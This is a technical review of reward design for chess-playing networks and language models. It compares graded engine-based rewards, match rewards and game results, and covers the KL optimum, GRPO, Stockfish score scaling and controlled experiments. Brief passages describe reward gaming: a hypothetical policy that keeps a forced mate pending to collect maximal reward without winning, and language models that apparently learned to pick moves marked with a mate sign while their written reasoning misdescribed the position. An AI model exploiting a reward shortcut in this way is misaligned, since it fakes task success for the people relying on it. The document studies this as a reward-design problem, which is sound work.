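At a β of 0.001, a gap of one percentage point in win probability multiplies the odds of choosing the better move over the worse one by about 22,000. Suppose the reference model plays one move 90% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the critic scores the rarer move 0.01 higher. The optimal policy then plays the rarer move about 245 times as often as the other. It nearly copies the critic's first choice wherever the reference model gives that move a reasonable chance.

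Substituting π* back into the objective shows why a graded reward resembles distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising the reward means minimising the distance from π*. That target depends only on the critic's scores and the reference model. Here the student learns from the teacher's scores for its own attempts, rather than from the teacher's answers as in ordinary distillation.

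With a small β, graded and match rewards from the same engine have almost the same optimum, which puts nearly all the probability on the engine's top-ranked move. The extra detail in the graded reward then affects how fast the model reaches that optimum and which mistakes it makes during training. With a larger β, the optima differ. In the position from the first section, the moves score 0.62, 0.53 and 0.48. If the reference model plays each a third of the time and β is 0.1, the graded optimum plays them 60%, 25% and 15% of the time, while the match optimum plays the best move 99.99% of the time.

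The formula also covers models that write out their reasoning. If the reward depends only on the final move, two answers that end in the same move keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. The optimum therefore changes how often the model reaches each move, but it does not favour sound reasoning among answers with the same move.

This analysis describes where ideal training would end if the policy could choose independently in each position. A real network uses the same parameters for every position, and its training stops before that point, so the model may remain far from π*.

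### How GRPO weakens the penalty

GRPO divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation, σ (sigma). The effective penalty is therefore about β × σ, which varies from one position to the next.

Suppose a group splits evenly between two moves whose scores differ by *d*. The scores then have a standard deviation of d / 2, so the exponent is d / (β × d / 2), or 2 / β, which doesn't depend on *d*. At a β of 0.1, the training pressure corresponds to multiplying the odds by exp(20), about 485 million, whether the moves differ by 0.8 or by 0.001. Without dividing by the standard deviation, a gap of 0.01 would multiply the odds by only 1.11.

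The exponent changes as one move becomes more common in the samples, but it still does not depend on the gap. Variation in a format bonus weakens the effect. If this variation raises the standard deviation to 0.05, a gap of 0.01 at the same β gives a multiplier of 7.4.

Under Dr. GRPO, β keeps its stated meaning. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* uses Dr. GRPO without a penalty, so its ideal optimum is the move with the highest reward, and the original model matters only as the starting point for training.

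### The same mistake on different scales

A trainer can also calculate a graded reward directly from centipawns, as exp(−loss / 120), where the loss is how many centipawns worse a move is than the engine's best move. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) used this formula for legal moves. The table compares this reward with the drop in win probability on the Lichess curve, assuming that the best move would keep the score unchanged.

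| Score before and after the move | Cost in win probability | exp(−loss / 120) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to −100 | 9.1 points | 0.43 |
| 0 to −300 | 25.1 points | 0.08 |
| +1000 to +900 | 1.1 points | 0.43 |
| +1000 to +500 | 11.2 points | 0.02 |
| +1000 to 0 | 47.5 points | 0.0002 |

Losing 100 centipawns lowers win probability about nine times as much from equality as from +1000, but the exponential reward is 0.43 in both cases. The reward also barely distinguishes a move that keeps a winning position at +500 from one that loses the winning advantage. It is close to zero for both moves, although the resulting drops in win probability differ by 36 percentage points. The exponential reward is most sensitive when losses are small, so a 10-centipawn loss already lowers it by 0.08.

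Within one position, the centipawn score, the exponential reward and the win probability all rank the moves in the same order, apart from ties. A model that could always find the top move would learn the same policy from any of them. Real models make mistakes, and the scale determines which mistakes training penalizes most. The win-probability scale gives more weight to positions where the game is still undecided, which is closer to the goal of winning.

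*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* uses the rank reward, which ignores the size of mistakes. The second-best of 30 moves earns 0.97, but the second-best of three earns 0.5. In either position, the second-best move could be almost as good as the best one, or it could lose the game.

Suppose only one of 30 moves avoids defeat. A model that always plays the second-best move gets a rank reward of 0.97, even though it always loses. A model that finds the saving move 90% of the time, and otherwise chooses at random from all 30, gets only 0.95 on average. However, ranks have the advantage of staying the same when engine developers stretch or compress the scoring scale.

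### Scores near certain victory

A reward based on win probability barely increases when the model improves an already winning position. On the Lichess curve, +1500 centipawns is a 99.6% win probability and +2000 is 99.9%. Such a small increase is reasonable if the model will win anyway, but a weak model may still need to learn how to finish the game.

The problem is worst when every forced mate counts as 100%, as in the labels of Ruoss and colleagues. A model could then receive the maximum reward at every turn by keeping a forced mate available without ever giving checkmate, until the game ended in a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule. With an outcome reward, it would receive 0.5 for the draw instead of 1 for a win.

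Raw centipawns have the opposite problem. An endgame tablebase stores the exact result of every position with only a few pieces. According to Stockfish's documentation, the engine has since version 16 reported a score of 200 pawns for reaching a won tablebase position, minus one centipawn for each half-move needed to get there. A score of 199.50 therefore means Stockfish has found a forced route to such a position in 25 moves.

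Suppose the best move scores +199.50 and another scores +9. Both should win easily, but the second scores 19,050 centipawns lower, so its exponential reward is practically zero. On the Lichess curve, its winning chance is only 3.5 percentage points lower. A trainer who uses raw centipawns would need to cap the scores or treat tablebase wins separately.

### Why draws can change the best move

Expected score and winning probability can disagree about which move is best. Compare a safe move with a risky one:

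| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Reward for winning only | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Risky | 20% | 10% | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A model rewarded only for winning learns to play the risky move, while one rewarded by expected score learns to play the safe one. The two moves are equally good when a draw is worth 0.1875 of a win. Chess tournaments normally count a draw as half a win, so expected score is the right reward for most purposes. The probability of winning would suit a player who must win the last game of a match.

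Outcome rewards also require a choice about how much a draw is worth. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a win, draw and loss, the model learns to maximise its expected score. Rewards of 1, 0 and −1 lead to the same policy, because they only stretch and shift the scale. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 make a draw worth the same as a loss.

A single evaluation cannot distinguish a guaranteed draw from an even chance of winning or losing, because both have an expected score of 0.5. Leela's networks have predicted separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss since July 2019, so a trainer can assign any value to a draw afterwards. Stockfish also reports all three probabilities, but it calculates them from its evaluation.

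### How Stockfish converts scores to wins, draws and losses

Stockfish's *WDL model* describes how the developers convert evaluations into chances of a win, draw or loss. They collect games between versions of the engine, count how often each evaluation led to each result, and fit curves to the counts. The games come from Fishtest, the project's testing system, and give each side 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. The developers define +100 centipawns as the score at which Stockfish has a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent.

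An older version of the model based its probabilities on the evaluation and the move number, and set the 50% mark at move 32. More recent versions replace the move number with the material on the board. Material is the total value of both sides' pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9, so a game starts with 78 points.

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a page from a site that tests new Stockfish builds, reproduces the developers' notes for an update of 1 September 2026. They fitted that model to about 109 million positions from two million games. At 58 points of material, the fitted values correspond to these curves, where *x* is the displayed score in centipawns:

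win = 1 / (1 + exp((100 − x) / 19.9))

loss = 1 / (1 + exp((100 + x) / 19.9))

The remaining probability is the chance of a draw. The next table compares the results with the Lichess formula.

| Score | Lichess win percentage | Stockfish win | Stockfish draw | Stockfish expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.7% | 98.7% | 50.0% |
| +50 | 54.6% | 7.5% | 92.4% | 53.7% |
| +100 | 59.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
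| +150 | 63.5% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 96.2% |
| +200 | 67.6% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 99.7% |

The two conversions describe different players. At +200, a strong human on Lichess still has many chances to make a mistake, while Stockfish almost always wins. This matters for training because Stockfish's curve is nearly flat beyond +200 and below −200. If all of a weak model's sampled moves leave it worse than −200, Stockfish's curve gives them almost identical expected scores, even if some lead to positions that are much easier to defend. The Lichess curve changes more gradually, so it separates these moves more clearly.

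Neither curve fits a language model that often blunders. According to Stockfish's documentation, even a negative evaluation could lead to a win against a weak player. A trainer could instead fit a curve to the model's own games, but would need to update it as the model improved.

### When the scale changes between versions

The meaning of a centipawn has also changed over time. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022) reproduces the developers' explanation that they adopted the 50% rule because the scale had been drifting from release to release. A 50% chance of winning corresponded to a Stockfish score of 113 centipawns in June 2020 and 167 by July 2022. Of that increase, 33 centipawns came between April and July 2022.

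The new rule keeps the 50% mark at +100, but the developers have to adjust the conversion as the engine changes. They divide the engine's internal score by a constant, which they raised from 328 to 345 in January 2024 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145*, 2024). Some later changes came from the method rather than the engine, such as an increase from 329 to 368 that accompanied a new fitting procedure (Next Chess Move, *Tweak and update the WDL model*). In January 2026 the constant rose from 377 to 385 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119*, 2026).

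The September 2026 update cut it from 385 to 304. A score previously displayed as +78 became roughly +100. The update changed only the displayed scores and probabilities, so Stockfish still chose the same moves.

Such an update therefore leaves match and rank rewards unchanged, but it can change graded rewards. A mistake that lost 78 centipawns before September 2026 loses about 100 afterwards, and its exponential reward falls from 0.52 to 0.43. On the Lichess curve, the loss from an equal position rises from 7.1 to 9.1 points. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes most of this difference if all the scores in a group come from the same version. Dr. GRPO keeps the difference, so the update would act like a small increase in the learning rate.

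Mixing Stockfish versions in one dataset causes a harder problem, because the same position can have two different labels. A critic network trained on those labels would learn a blend of the two scales. A trainer can avoid this by scoring every position with the same version, or by converting old scores to the new scale.

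## Dedicated chess networks trained on game results, engine scores or both

Developers have trained dedicated chess programs on game results since the 1990s, usually with some help from search. These programs show how well a system can learn from win-loss results, and how much difference adding scores for individual positions or moves makes.

### KnightCap: carrying the result back through the game

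KnightCap learned by playing on an internet chess server in the late 1990s. It scored a position as a weighted sum of features, such as the pieces on the board or a bonus for castling, and chose its moves by minimax search. Learning changed only the weights. The learning method, which Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver call TDLeaf(λ) in *KnightCap*, moves each evaluation towards later evaluations in the same game and counts the actual result as the last one.

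Let J(x_t) be the evaluation at the program's turn *t*, and let d_t = J(x_{t+1}) − J(x_t) be the change by its next turn. After each game, the weights *w* change as follows:

w ← w + α Σ_t ∇J(x_t) (d_t + λd_{t+1} + λ²d_{t+2} + …)

The learning rate is α, and ∇J(x_t) measures how much each weight affects the evaluation. The position x_t is the end of the best line that the search found (a "leaf" of the search tree), because the search takes its score from there.

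The parameter λ sets how strongly a change in evaluation affects the corrections to earlier positions. Suppose the evaluations at four successive turns are +0.1, +0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1, and KnightCap then loses, which counts as −1. The changes are +0.1, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.4. With λ at 0, the first position's correction is the next change, +0.1. With λ at 1, it is the sum of all the changes, −1.1, which equals the result minus the first evaluation. Baxter and colleagues used 0.7, which gives −0.53. They chose this value to fit the usual delay before a mistake takes effect. At that setting, a change ten turns later counts 3% as much as an immediate one.

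KnightCap's training method also allowed for opponents' blunders. A fall in the evaluation probably means that KnightCap made a mistake, but a rise may only mean that the opponent did. The method therefore set each rise to zero unless KnightCap had predicted the opponent's move. With some rises removed, the changes in evaluation no longer add up to the game's result, so even a won game can lower the evaluations of some positions.

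KnightCap began with sensible values for the pieces and zero for everything else. After 25 games without learning, its rating was 1650, give or take 50. After 308 games with learning, played over three days, it had reached 2150, the level of a human master. *TDLeaf(lambda)*, the companion paper by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, gives 2100 for the same number of games. Two repeat runs ended at a similar level, although one took nearly twice as long, partly because the program had less memory.

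KnightCap learned from only 308 game results, whereas separating two similar moves in one position can take 1,600 games. It could learn from so few because each weight applies to every position in which its feature occurs, and because the search already handled short-term tactics. Its starting weights and choice of opponents also mattered. When Baxter and colleagues set every weight to the value of a pawn, the program started at a rating of about 1250 and gained only 300 points in more than 1,000 games. A version that learned from 600 games against itself scored only 11% against the version that had learned on the server.

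These experiments did not compare different values of λ, so they cannot show how much the intermediate evaluations contributed. Baxter and colleagues suggest that λ = 1 might work better at the start of training for a program with poor weights, because its evaluations of later positions would be too unreliable to learn from. A graded reward from a weak critic may be too unreliable for the same reason.

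### AlphaZero: results for the evaluation, search for the moves

AlphaZero (2017) used no human opponents or hand-written features. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), AlphaZero's network has a policy output trained on the visit counts of the tree search and a value output trained on the result of the game.

In AlphaZero, the game result affects the policy only through the value output that guides the search, so AlphaZero is not a pure example of learning from a sparse reward.

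*A0C* (2018), which adapts AlphaZero to continuous actions, calls the game result an unbiased but high-variance target. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that a long game adds many positions to the training data but only one independent result. Its remedy, Go-Exploit, starts many self-play games from positions partway through earlier games, so they finish sooner. In 9×9 Go, this raised the number of finished games per learning step from 75 to more than 147. The value output also became more accurate, and the paper suggests the extra results as one possible reason.

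*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives a clearer picture of the computation required. Braun trained a network of 6.3 million parameters from random weights in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. The run finished 3.25 million games and used an estimated 100 billion search simulations, or about 31,000 per game result. It made 836.6 million training presentations, at a planned four per new position. This implies roughly 209 million positions, or about 64 per game result, each with a search-based training target for choosing moves.

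The finished network reached 1,658 Elo when it played the policy's first choice without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move and 3,251 with 100,000. These ratings come from matches against Stockfish 13 at fixed search limits, so they cannot be compared with Lichess ratings. The gap of almost 1,600 points between the lowest and highest ratings comes entirely from search at playing time, which most chess-playing language models do not have.

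AlphaZero shows a similar pattern. Ruoss and colleagues tested a 2020 version trained on 44 million games. In their tournament, it had an Elo rating of 2470 with 400 simulations per move, 1992 when it used the value output to score the position after each legal move and picked the best, and 1777 with the policy alone. Without a tree search, the value output, which had learned only from game results, therefore played better than the policy, although it had the advantage of looking one move ahead.

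### Blending a score with the result

A trainer need not choose between search scores and results. The neural network in a Stockfish-style engine learns to evaluate positions from stored games, and its training code has a setting that mixes the two. The setting is also called λ, but it has a different job from the λ in KnightCap. The code first converts the engine's score to an expected score *p* between 0 and 1. With *z* as the game result, the target is in essence

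target = λp + (1 − λ)z

The weight λ sets the engine score's share of the training target, from 0 (results only) to 1 (engine scores only). If the engine gives a position 0.6 and the player goes on to lose, the target at λ = 0.75 is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.45. In the forum discussion *NNUE — Newbie Questions* (jdart and Witek, 2022), jdart reports a λ of 0.75 for the then-latest version of the engine Arasan and believes that recent Stockfish versions used 1.

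The best blend depends on how much data there is. Suppose the engine misjudges a type of position by *b*, and the network has effectively seen *n* results from such positions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 each. The expected squared error of the blended target is

λ²b² + (1 − λ)² × 0.25 / n

This is smallest when

λ = (0.25 / n) / (b² + 0.25 / n)

With an engine error of 0.05, the formula gives these weights:

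| Results per type of position | Best weight on the engine score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 33 | 75% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 10% |

With little data, training should rely almost entirely on engine scores. As game results accumulate, their noise averages out but the engine's error remains, so results should get more weight. The calculation assumes the results come from players whose chances the trainer wants to predict.

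Leela's developers faced a similar choice, but their scores came from Leela's own search. The search value *q* averages the network's evaluations of the positions it explored. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018), a post by one of the developers, argues that training on *q* teaches the network to match a stronger version of itself, because the network plays better with 800 positions of search than without search. The post recommends averaging *q* with the game result *z*, as developers at Oracle had suggested, to keep *q* from drifting into a feedback loop of nonsensical values.

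If the network overrates a type of position by 0.2 and the search is too shallow to correct the error, training on *q* alone leaves it at 0.2. If the target is instead half *q* and half the game result *z*, and the results are accurate on average, the error falls to 0.1 once the network has learned the new targets, then to 0.05 and so on, because each new *q* comes from the corrected network. A fixed engine's scores don't improve during training, so if Stockfish overrates the position by 0.2, an equal blend of its score and the result leaves an error of 0.1 however long training lasts.

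Cyanogenoid's experiments tested learning from a teacher network on a fixed collection of games, without search. A small network trained this way closed about half the gap between a small network without a teacher and the larger teacher. Its move-prediction error was 1.546, compared with 1.591 without a teacher and 1.496 for the teacher itself. The teacher's detailed targets also helped a student of the same size learn much faster at first. Before the first cut in the learning rate, this student was about as accurate as the teacher had been just before the second. But it ended up no better than the teacher, and perhaps slightly worse. The experiments measured prediction error and didn't test the networks in games, so the effect on playing strength is less certain.

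Leela adopted a blend the following year. *End of era* (crem, 2019) announced that a new training run, test60, would add a fraction of the search value to the game result. The same run introduced a larger network, separate probabilities for wins, draws and losses, and a new rule for how long to search, so we can infer little about the effect of the blend alone from the run's strength.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a later Leela-style network with separate value outputs for the game result, the search value, and an average of the search values over roughly the next six moves. This avoids choosing a single blend of the signals, and the shared part of the network still learns from all three. Earlier research on Go found that extra targets of this kind speed up learning.

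### Ten million games scored by Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues trained their networks on engine scores alone, without game results. They took ten million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds scoring each position and each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion move scores and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They converted each score to a win percentage and sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the bin for a given position and move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the one with the highest expected win percentage.

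This is supervised learning, so the network learns to predict labels and never gets a reward for its own moves. But one experiment by Ruoss and colleagues comes close to comparing graded and match rewards. They compared three training targets for a small network of 9 million parameters: the score of each move, the score of each position, and only the name of Stockfish's best move. A player can use the position scores by comparing the positions after each legal move.

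| Target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move found | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move scores | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| Position scores | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The Elo columns show each network's lead over the one trained on best moves. Move scores have an advantage in the first of these columns because each position has about 29 legal moves, so it supplies about 29 times as many examples. In the last column, where all three networks trained on 40 million examples, move scores no longer lead position scores, but both remain about 250 points ahead of best moves. That lead corresponds to an expected score of about 81%.

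To label a position with its best move, Stockfish had to score every legal move, while a position score needed only one calculation. The best-move labels therefore took about 29 times as much engine time per example, yet produced a weaker player than the position scores did. Ruoss and colleagues attribute the gap in strength mainly to the information lost by keeping only the best move, and they suspect that a target covering all the moves would largely close it.

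The network trained on best moves chose Stockfish's move 56.7% of the time, almost as often as the one trained on position scores (58.5%), but it solved far fewer puzzles. This is probably because its mistakes were worse, since its training did not distinguish the second-best move from a blunder.

This is good evidence that networks learn more per example from graded labels than from best-move labels. It does not measure the effect of a graded reward in reinforcement learning. The difference could be larger there, because a model trained with a match reward learns nothing until it samples the best move, while a supervised network is given the right answer in every example. It could also be smaller, because a graded reward scores only the moves that the model samples.

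A rough score for every move seems to work about as well as a precise one, at least for a small network. With only 16 bins, each more than six percentage points wide, the small network solved 83.0% of puzzles, compared with 83.8% for 128 bins. Giving Stockfish half a second per move instead of 50 milliseconds didn't help either. The network solved 83.3% of puzzles with the slower labels and 84.0% with the faster ones. These tests used 1,000 puzzles, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

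The largest network solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. Its Lichess rating was 2895 in fast games against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, but only 2299 in games mostly against other programs. Stockfish, using the same settings that produced the labels, solved 99.8% of the puzzles and was rated 2713 against programs. The network thus approximated Stockfish well, but its rating against programs was about 400 points lower.

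Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap of almost 600 points between the network's ratings against humans and against programs. First, humans and programs form largely separate pools on Lichess, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Second, programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. Strong players who reviewed its games found that in most of its losses to programs, a single tactical blunder explained the result. Third, humans tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, and the network had trouble converting winning positions into wins.

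### Why the network failed to finish won games

The problem came from the labels, which counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. The top bin also covered everything above 99.2%, which on the Lichess curve means any advantage of more than about 1,316 centipawns. Many moves in an overwhelming position therefore had the same label, so the network was not trained to prefer the quickest win.

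In one game, the 9-million-parameter network could have forced mate in three moves with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that led to mate in five. The slower mate would still have won if the network had played it out. However, the network selects each move with no memory of the line it was following, so it could start one winning line, switch to another on the next move and make no progress.

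The longer a player takes to finish a winning game, the more chances there are to throw away the win. If each move carries a 1% risk of doing so, a player who mates in three moves fails about 3% of the time, and one who takes 30 moves fails about 26% of the time. Ruoss and colleagues report that their network sometimes drew winning games that it prolonged, and could even lose them.

To fix this, they used Stockfish whenever the network scored its five best moves above 99%. If Stockfish also rated all five that highly, they played the one Stockfish ranked highest. The Lichess ratings therefore reflect Stockfish's help in finishing won games. The network's only input is the current position, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. As a second workaround, the program checked for such moves and set their value to 50%.

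An outcome reward penalises such failures, but it gives the same 1 for a quick win and a slow one. Braun tried to encourage faster wins by discounting later results. At an illustrative discount factor of 0.99 per move, a win in three moves is worth 0.97 and a win in 30 is worth 0.74. Discounting can also favour risky play, because an attempt to win in three moves that works only 80% of the time would be worth 0.78, more than a certain win in 30. Braun leaves open whether discounting helped.

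### What changes when the training signal changes

Comparing networks trained on results with networks trained on engine scores may be misleading. The table lists four networks that choose moves by scoring either the position after each legal move or the move itself, without further search. Monroe and Chalmers calibrated their ratings to those of Ruoss and colleagues by playing 1,000 games against the 270-million-parameter network.

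| Network | Parameters | Games in training data | Source of its scores | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, value output | 27.6 million | 44 million | Game results | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, small | 9 million | 10 million | Stockfish | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Ruoss and colleagues, large | 270 million | 10 million | Stockfish | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Monroe and Chalmers, large | 243 million | 500 million | Results and Leela's search | 2385 | 97.6% |

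The small Stockfish-trained network roughly matched AlphaZero's value output with a third of the parameters and less than a quarter of the games, as we would expect if engine scores carry more information than results. But AlphaZero had to generate its own games, starting from random play, and the networks also differ in design. The last row suggests the opposite, since the best network was never trained on Stockfish scores. But that network also had 50 times as many games and a design made for chess.

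Such differences can easily outweigh the choice of target. When Ruoss and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple convolutional network, the type AlphaZero uses, puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3% to 17.3%, although they had not tuned the convolutional version much. Leaving the training positions in their natural proportions, with common openings repeated many times, reduced accuracy to 49.9%. Switching from move scores to best moves lowered it by only 17.6 points.

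*Chessformer* (2026), a later study of Leela-style networks, concludes that the strength of the search that produced the training games matters far more than the type of network guiding that search. It found that networks trained on games from two different network designs ended up almost equally strong.

Networks trained on different sources sometimes disagree. Monroe and Chalmers describe a game in which Leela, in a losing position, built a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break through. Their network gave a 76% chance of a draw, while Stockfish, after searching 11 billion positions, still scored the position at +7 for the other side. A network trained on Stockfish's scores would have been given the wrong label for this position. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

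A fairer test starts from one network and changes only the further training. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, took a released Leela network that plays from its policy alone and trained it further through self-play. Their aim was to improve its results in games, but they did not wait for the end of the game to assign credit. They calculated the advantage of each move from the network's own value output *v*, an expected score that the original training had fitted to game results:

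advantage = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

*s* is the position before the move and *s′* is the position after it, which the network sees from the opponent's side. If the network gives the player an expected score of 0.60 before the move and the opponent 0.35 after it, the move earns (1 − 0.35) − 0.60 = +0.05. Each move therefore gets graded credit from a critic that learned from wins and losses instead of from Stockfish. The value output also keeps learning during self-play, so later games can correct it. GRPO divides advantages by their standard deviation, but Miłosz and colleagues did not, because they wanted to keep the advantages in units of expected score.

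After about 2,000 training steps, puzzle accuracy had risen from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%. Playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly. The gains were small, but the network was already very strong. They depended on a penalty that kept the policy from dropping moves that the original network had rated highly. Without any such restraint, self-play collapsed onto a single opening line, and the network became much less likely to find long mates.

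The gains came almost entirely from puzzles that the original network had nearly solved. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the solution was already its second choice. Training moved many of these solutions to first place, but it did not recover any solution to which the original network had given less than about a 5% probability.

For comparison, Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network on puzzles alone. It made the largest tactical gains in the study but lost about 260 Elo points in play, which lowered its expected score against the original network to about 18%. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor substitute for results in full games, even for a dedicated chess network.

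## Controlled comparisons of rewards in language models

To test a reward fairly, researchers train the same model on the same positions several times and change only the reward. Hwang and colleagues ran the most direct test of this kind in chess, comparing a match reward with a graded one. Other researchers have compared graded scores with each other, or tried partial credit that does not come from an engine. None of these researchers trained a language model on the results of its games.

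### A match reward against a win probability

Hwang and colleagues trained three open language models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and Meta's Llama3.1-8B. The last number in each name is the parameter count in billions. The 19,200 training positions came from Lichess puzzles, with one position for each move of a solution. Each run had 150 training steps of 128 positions, so the model saw every position once. The model wrote eight answers to each, or 153,600 per run. The prompt described the position and listed the legal moves, and the model had to reason in writing before naming a move.

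The match runs rewarded only the puzzle's solution, and the graded runs used the win probability predicted by the network of Ruoss and colleagues. Both sets of runs also gave bonuses of 0.1 each for correct formatting and for answering in English.

With the match reward, two of the three models failed to learn. With the graded reward, accuracy levelled off at 25–30% on 10,000 test puzzles, where a model had to find every move of the solution. For comparison, a chess model rated 1800 Elo solves 66.5%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that graded rewards "often" do better than match rewards, and that qualification is appropriate because they tested only three models.

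The graded reward did better even though the test, if anything, favoured the match reward. Puzzle accuracy and the match reward both count only whether the model plays the solution, whereas a graded reward can train an uncertain model to play safe. Suppose that, in positions the model cannot tell apart, a sacrifice is the solution 40% of the time. The sacrifice scores 0.95 when it works and 0.10 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.44, while a quiet move always scores 0.60 but is never the solution. The graded reward would then train the model to play the quiet move and fail the puzzle, while the match reward would train it to sacrifice.

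The most likely reason is that the match reward rarely gave the models anything to learn from. *VAM* reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version of the smaller Qwen model trained to follow instructions, named the solution in 5.7% of 800,000 attempts at similar positions. The 7B version did so in 8.9%. Choosing at random from 30 legal moves would succeed 3.3% of the time. At the models' rates, at least 62% of groups of eight answers from the smaller model would contain no solution, and at least 47% from the larger one.

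A small entropy bonus, which rewards the model for less predictable text, may also have helped turn slow learning into collapse in the failed runs. When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, only this bonus and the penalty for diverging from the reference model affect the policy. After training with the match reward, Llama3.1-8B produced strings such as "all bishop tried surfing g4 d8", and Qwen2.5-3B wrote fluent-sounding nonsense without naming a legal move. Training with the match reward but without the bonus would test this explanation.

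Sampling error from using 10,000 puzzles is only about half a percentage point for each accuracy figure. Differences between training runs could be much larger, because reinforcement learning sometimes collapses with one random seed but not another. Two failures in three models make bad luck a less likely explanation, but repeated runs would be stronger evidence.

The experiment was also short. With the weak penalty that Hwang and colleagues used (a β of 0.001), both rewards have almost the same ideal policy on a puzzle. The results therefore show that the graded reward got the models to start learning within 150 steps. A match reward might do as well in a longer run if the model found enough solutions to start learning.

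### Why the graded runs stopped improving

Errors in the critic cannot explain a ceiling of 25–30%. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues solve 89–95% of the same test puzzles, so a model that copied the critic's choices would have done far better.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the models' poor knowledge of chess before training. They tested this knowledge separately and concluded that reinforcement learning alone may not make up the deficit. In an additional experiment, the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B did better than the base version after the same kind of reinforcement learning. It had also scored higher on the knowledge tests, partly because it followed the answer format more reliably.

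Tests by Liu and colleagues on a different model support this explanation. They gave Qwen3-8B a position and a square, and asked for the piece on that square and its legal moves. The model named the right piece 36% of the time, and only 14% of the moves it listed were legal. Supervised training on chess text and worked examples raised these figures to 70.5% and 52%. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy in naming pieces to 79%, but the share of listed moves that were legal rose only to 53%. The model thus learned hardly anything about legal moves from the reward.

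Hwang and colleagues also tried to supply the missing knowledge by training their models on 979 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model before applying reinforcement learning. This did not produce a meaningful improvement either, according to the summary in *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026).

The o3 set may have been too small for its worked examples to help. Tang and colleagues used about 39,000 examples, in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash explained solutions that Stockfish had found. Their starting model, a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, had almost no success on the test puzzles. After supervised training, it found the first move of 20.1% of the puzzles with 8,000 examples, 29.7% with 16,000 and 40.9% with 39,000. Accuracy was still rising at 39,000 examples, 40 times as many as in the o3 set, so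 the o3 experiment does not rule out a benefit from worked examples.

A reward for the final move also does little to correct the reasoning before it. Hwang and colleagues print an answer that Qwen2.5-7B gave after graded training, for a position where White has one queen and no rooks. The answer refers to White's "two queens and the rook", then uses the queen to capture a pawn on d5 that another pawn protects, which loses the queen. White could have taken an undefended rook on d4 instead. The text is orderly and readable, unlike the output of the collapsed models, but it misdescribes the position.

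### What the move notation gives away

The prompts used by Hwang and colleagues listed the legal moves in standard algebraic notation, which marks check with a plus sign and checkmate with a hash sign. This allows a shortcut that neither reward was meant to teach, because a model can solve any mate-in-one puzzle by picking the move with the hash sign, without understanding the position.

In one printed answer, Qwen2.5-3B, after graded training, chose a queen move to g7 that the move list marked as checkmate. Its explanation places the black king in the centre, although the king is in the corner, and calls the mating move a "possible capture method". The model may have learned to associate that mark with a high reward.

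When Hwang and colleagues switched to a notation that gives only the starting and destination squares, such as e2e4, accuracy fell substantially. They suggest that the models had seen less of this notation before training. *VAM* points instead to the absence of check and mate marks, and avoids using the marks for that reason. Both explanations fit the drop, but adding the marks to the plain notation, or removing them from the standard one, would distinguish between them.

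Both rewards came with the same prompts, so the marks do not directly favour either. But a graded reward gives close to 1 for a marked mate and often a high value for a strong check, so it could quickly teach a preference for marked moves. Some of the reported learning speed may come from this shortcut. The shortcut helps much less in longer puzzles, where the first moves of the solution carry no mate mark.

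Without the list of legal moves, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B learned nothing useful, even from the graded reward. Describing the position by its current layout, the moves that led to it, or both made little difference.

### Comparing graded scores

Hwang and colleagues also compared the win probability with a rank reward, calculated from the critic's ordering of the legal moves. Their printed formula gives the best move 0 and the worst move 1. This is evidently a mistake, since a model trained on it would have learned to play the worst move.

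Qwen2.5-7B improved faster at first with the rank reward but ended at a similar level with either reward. Llama3.1-8B did better with the win-probability reward throughout training, although Hwang and colleagues describe its final results as similar too.

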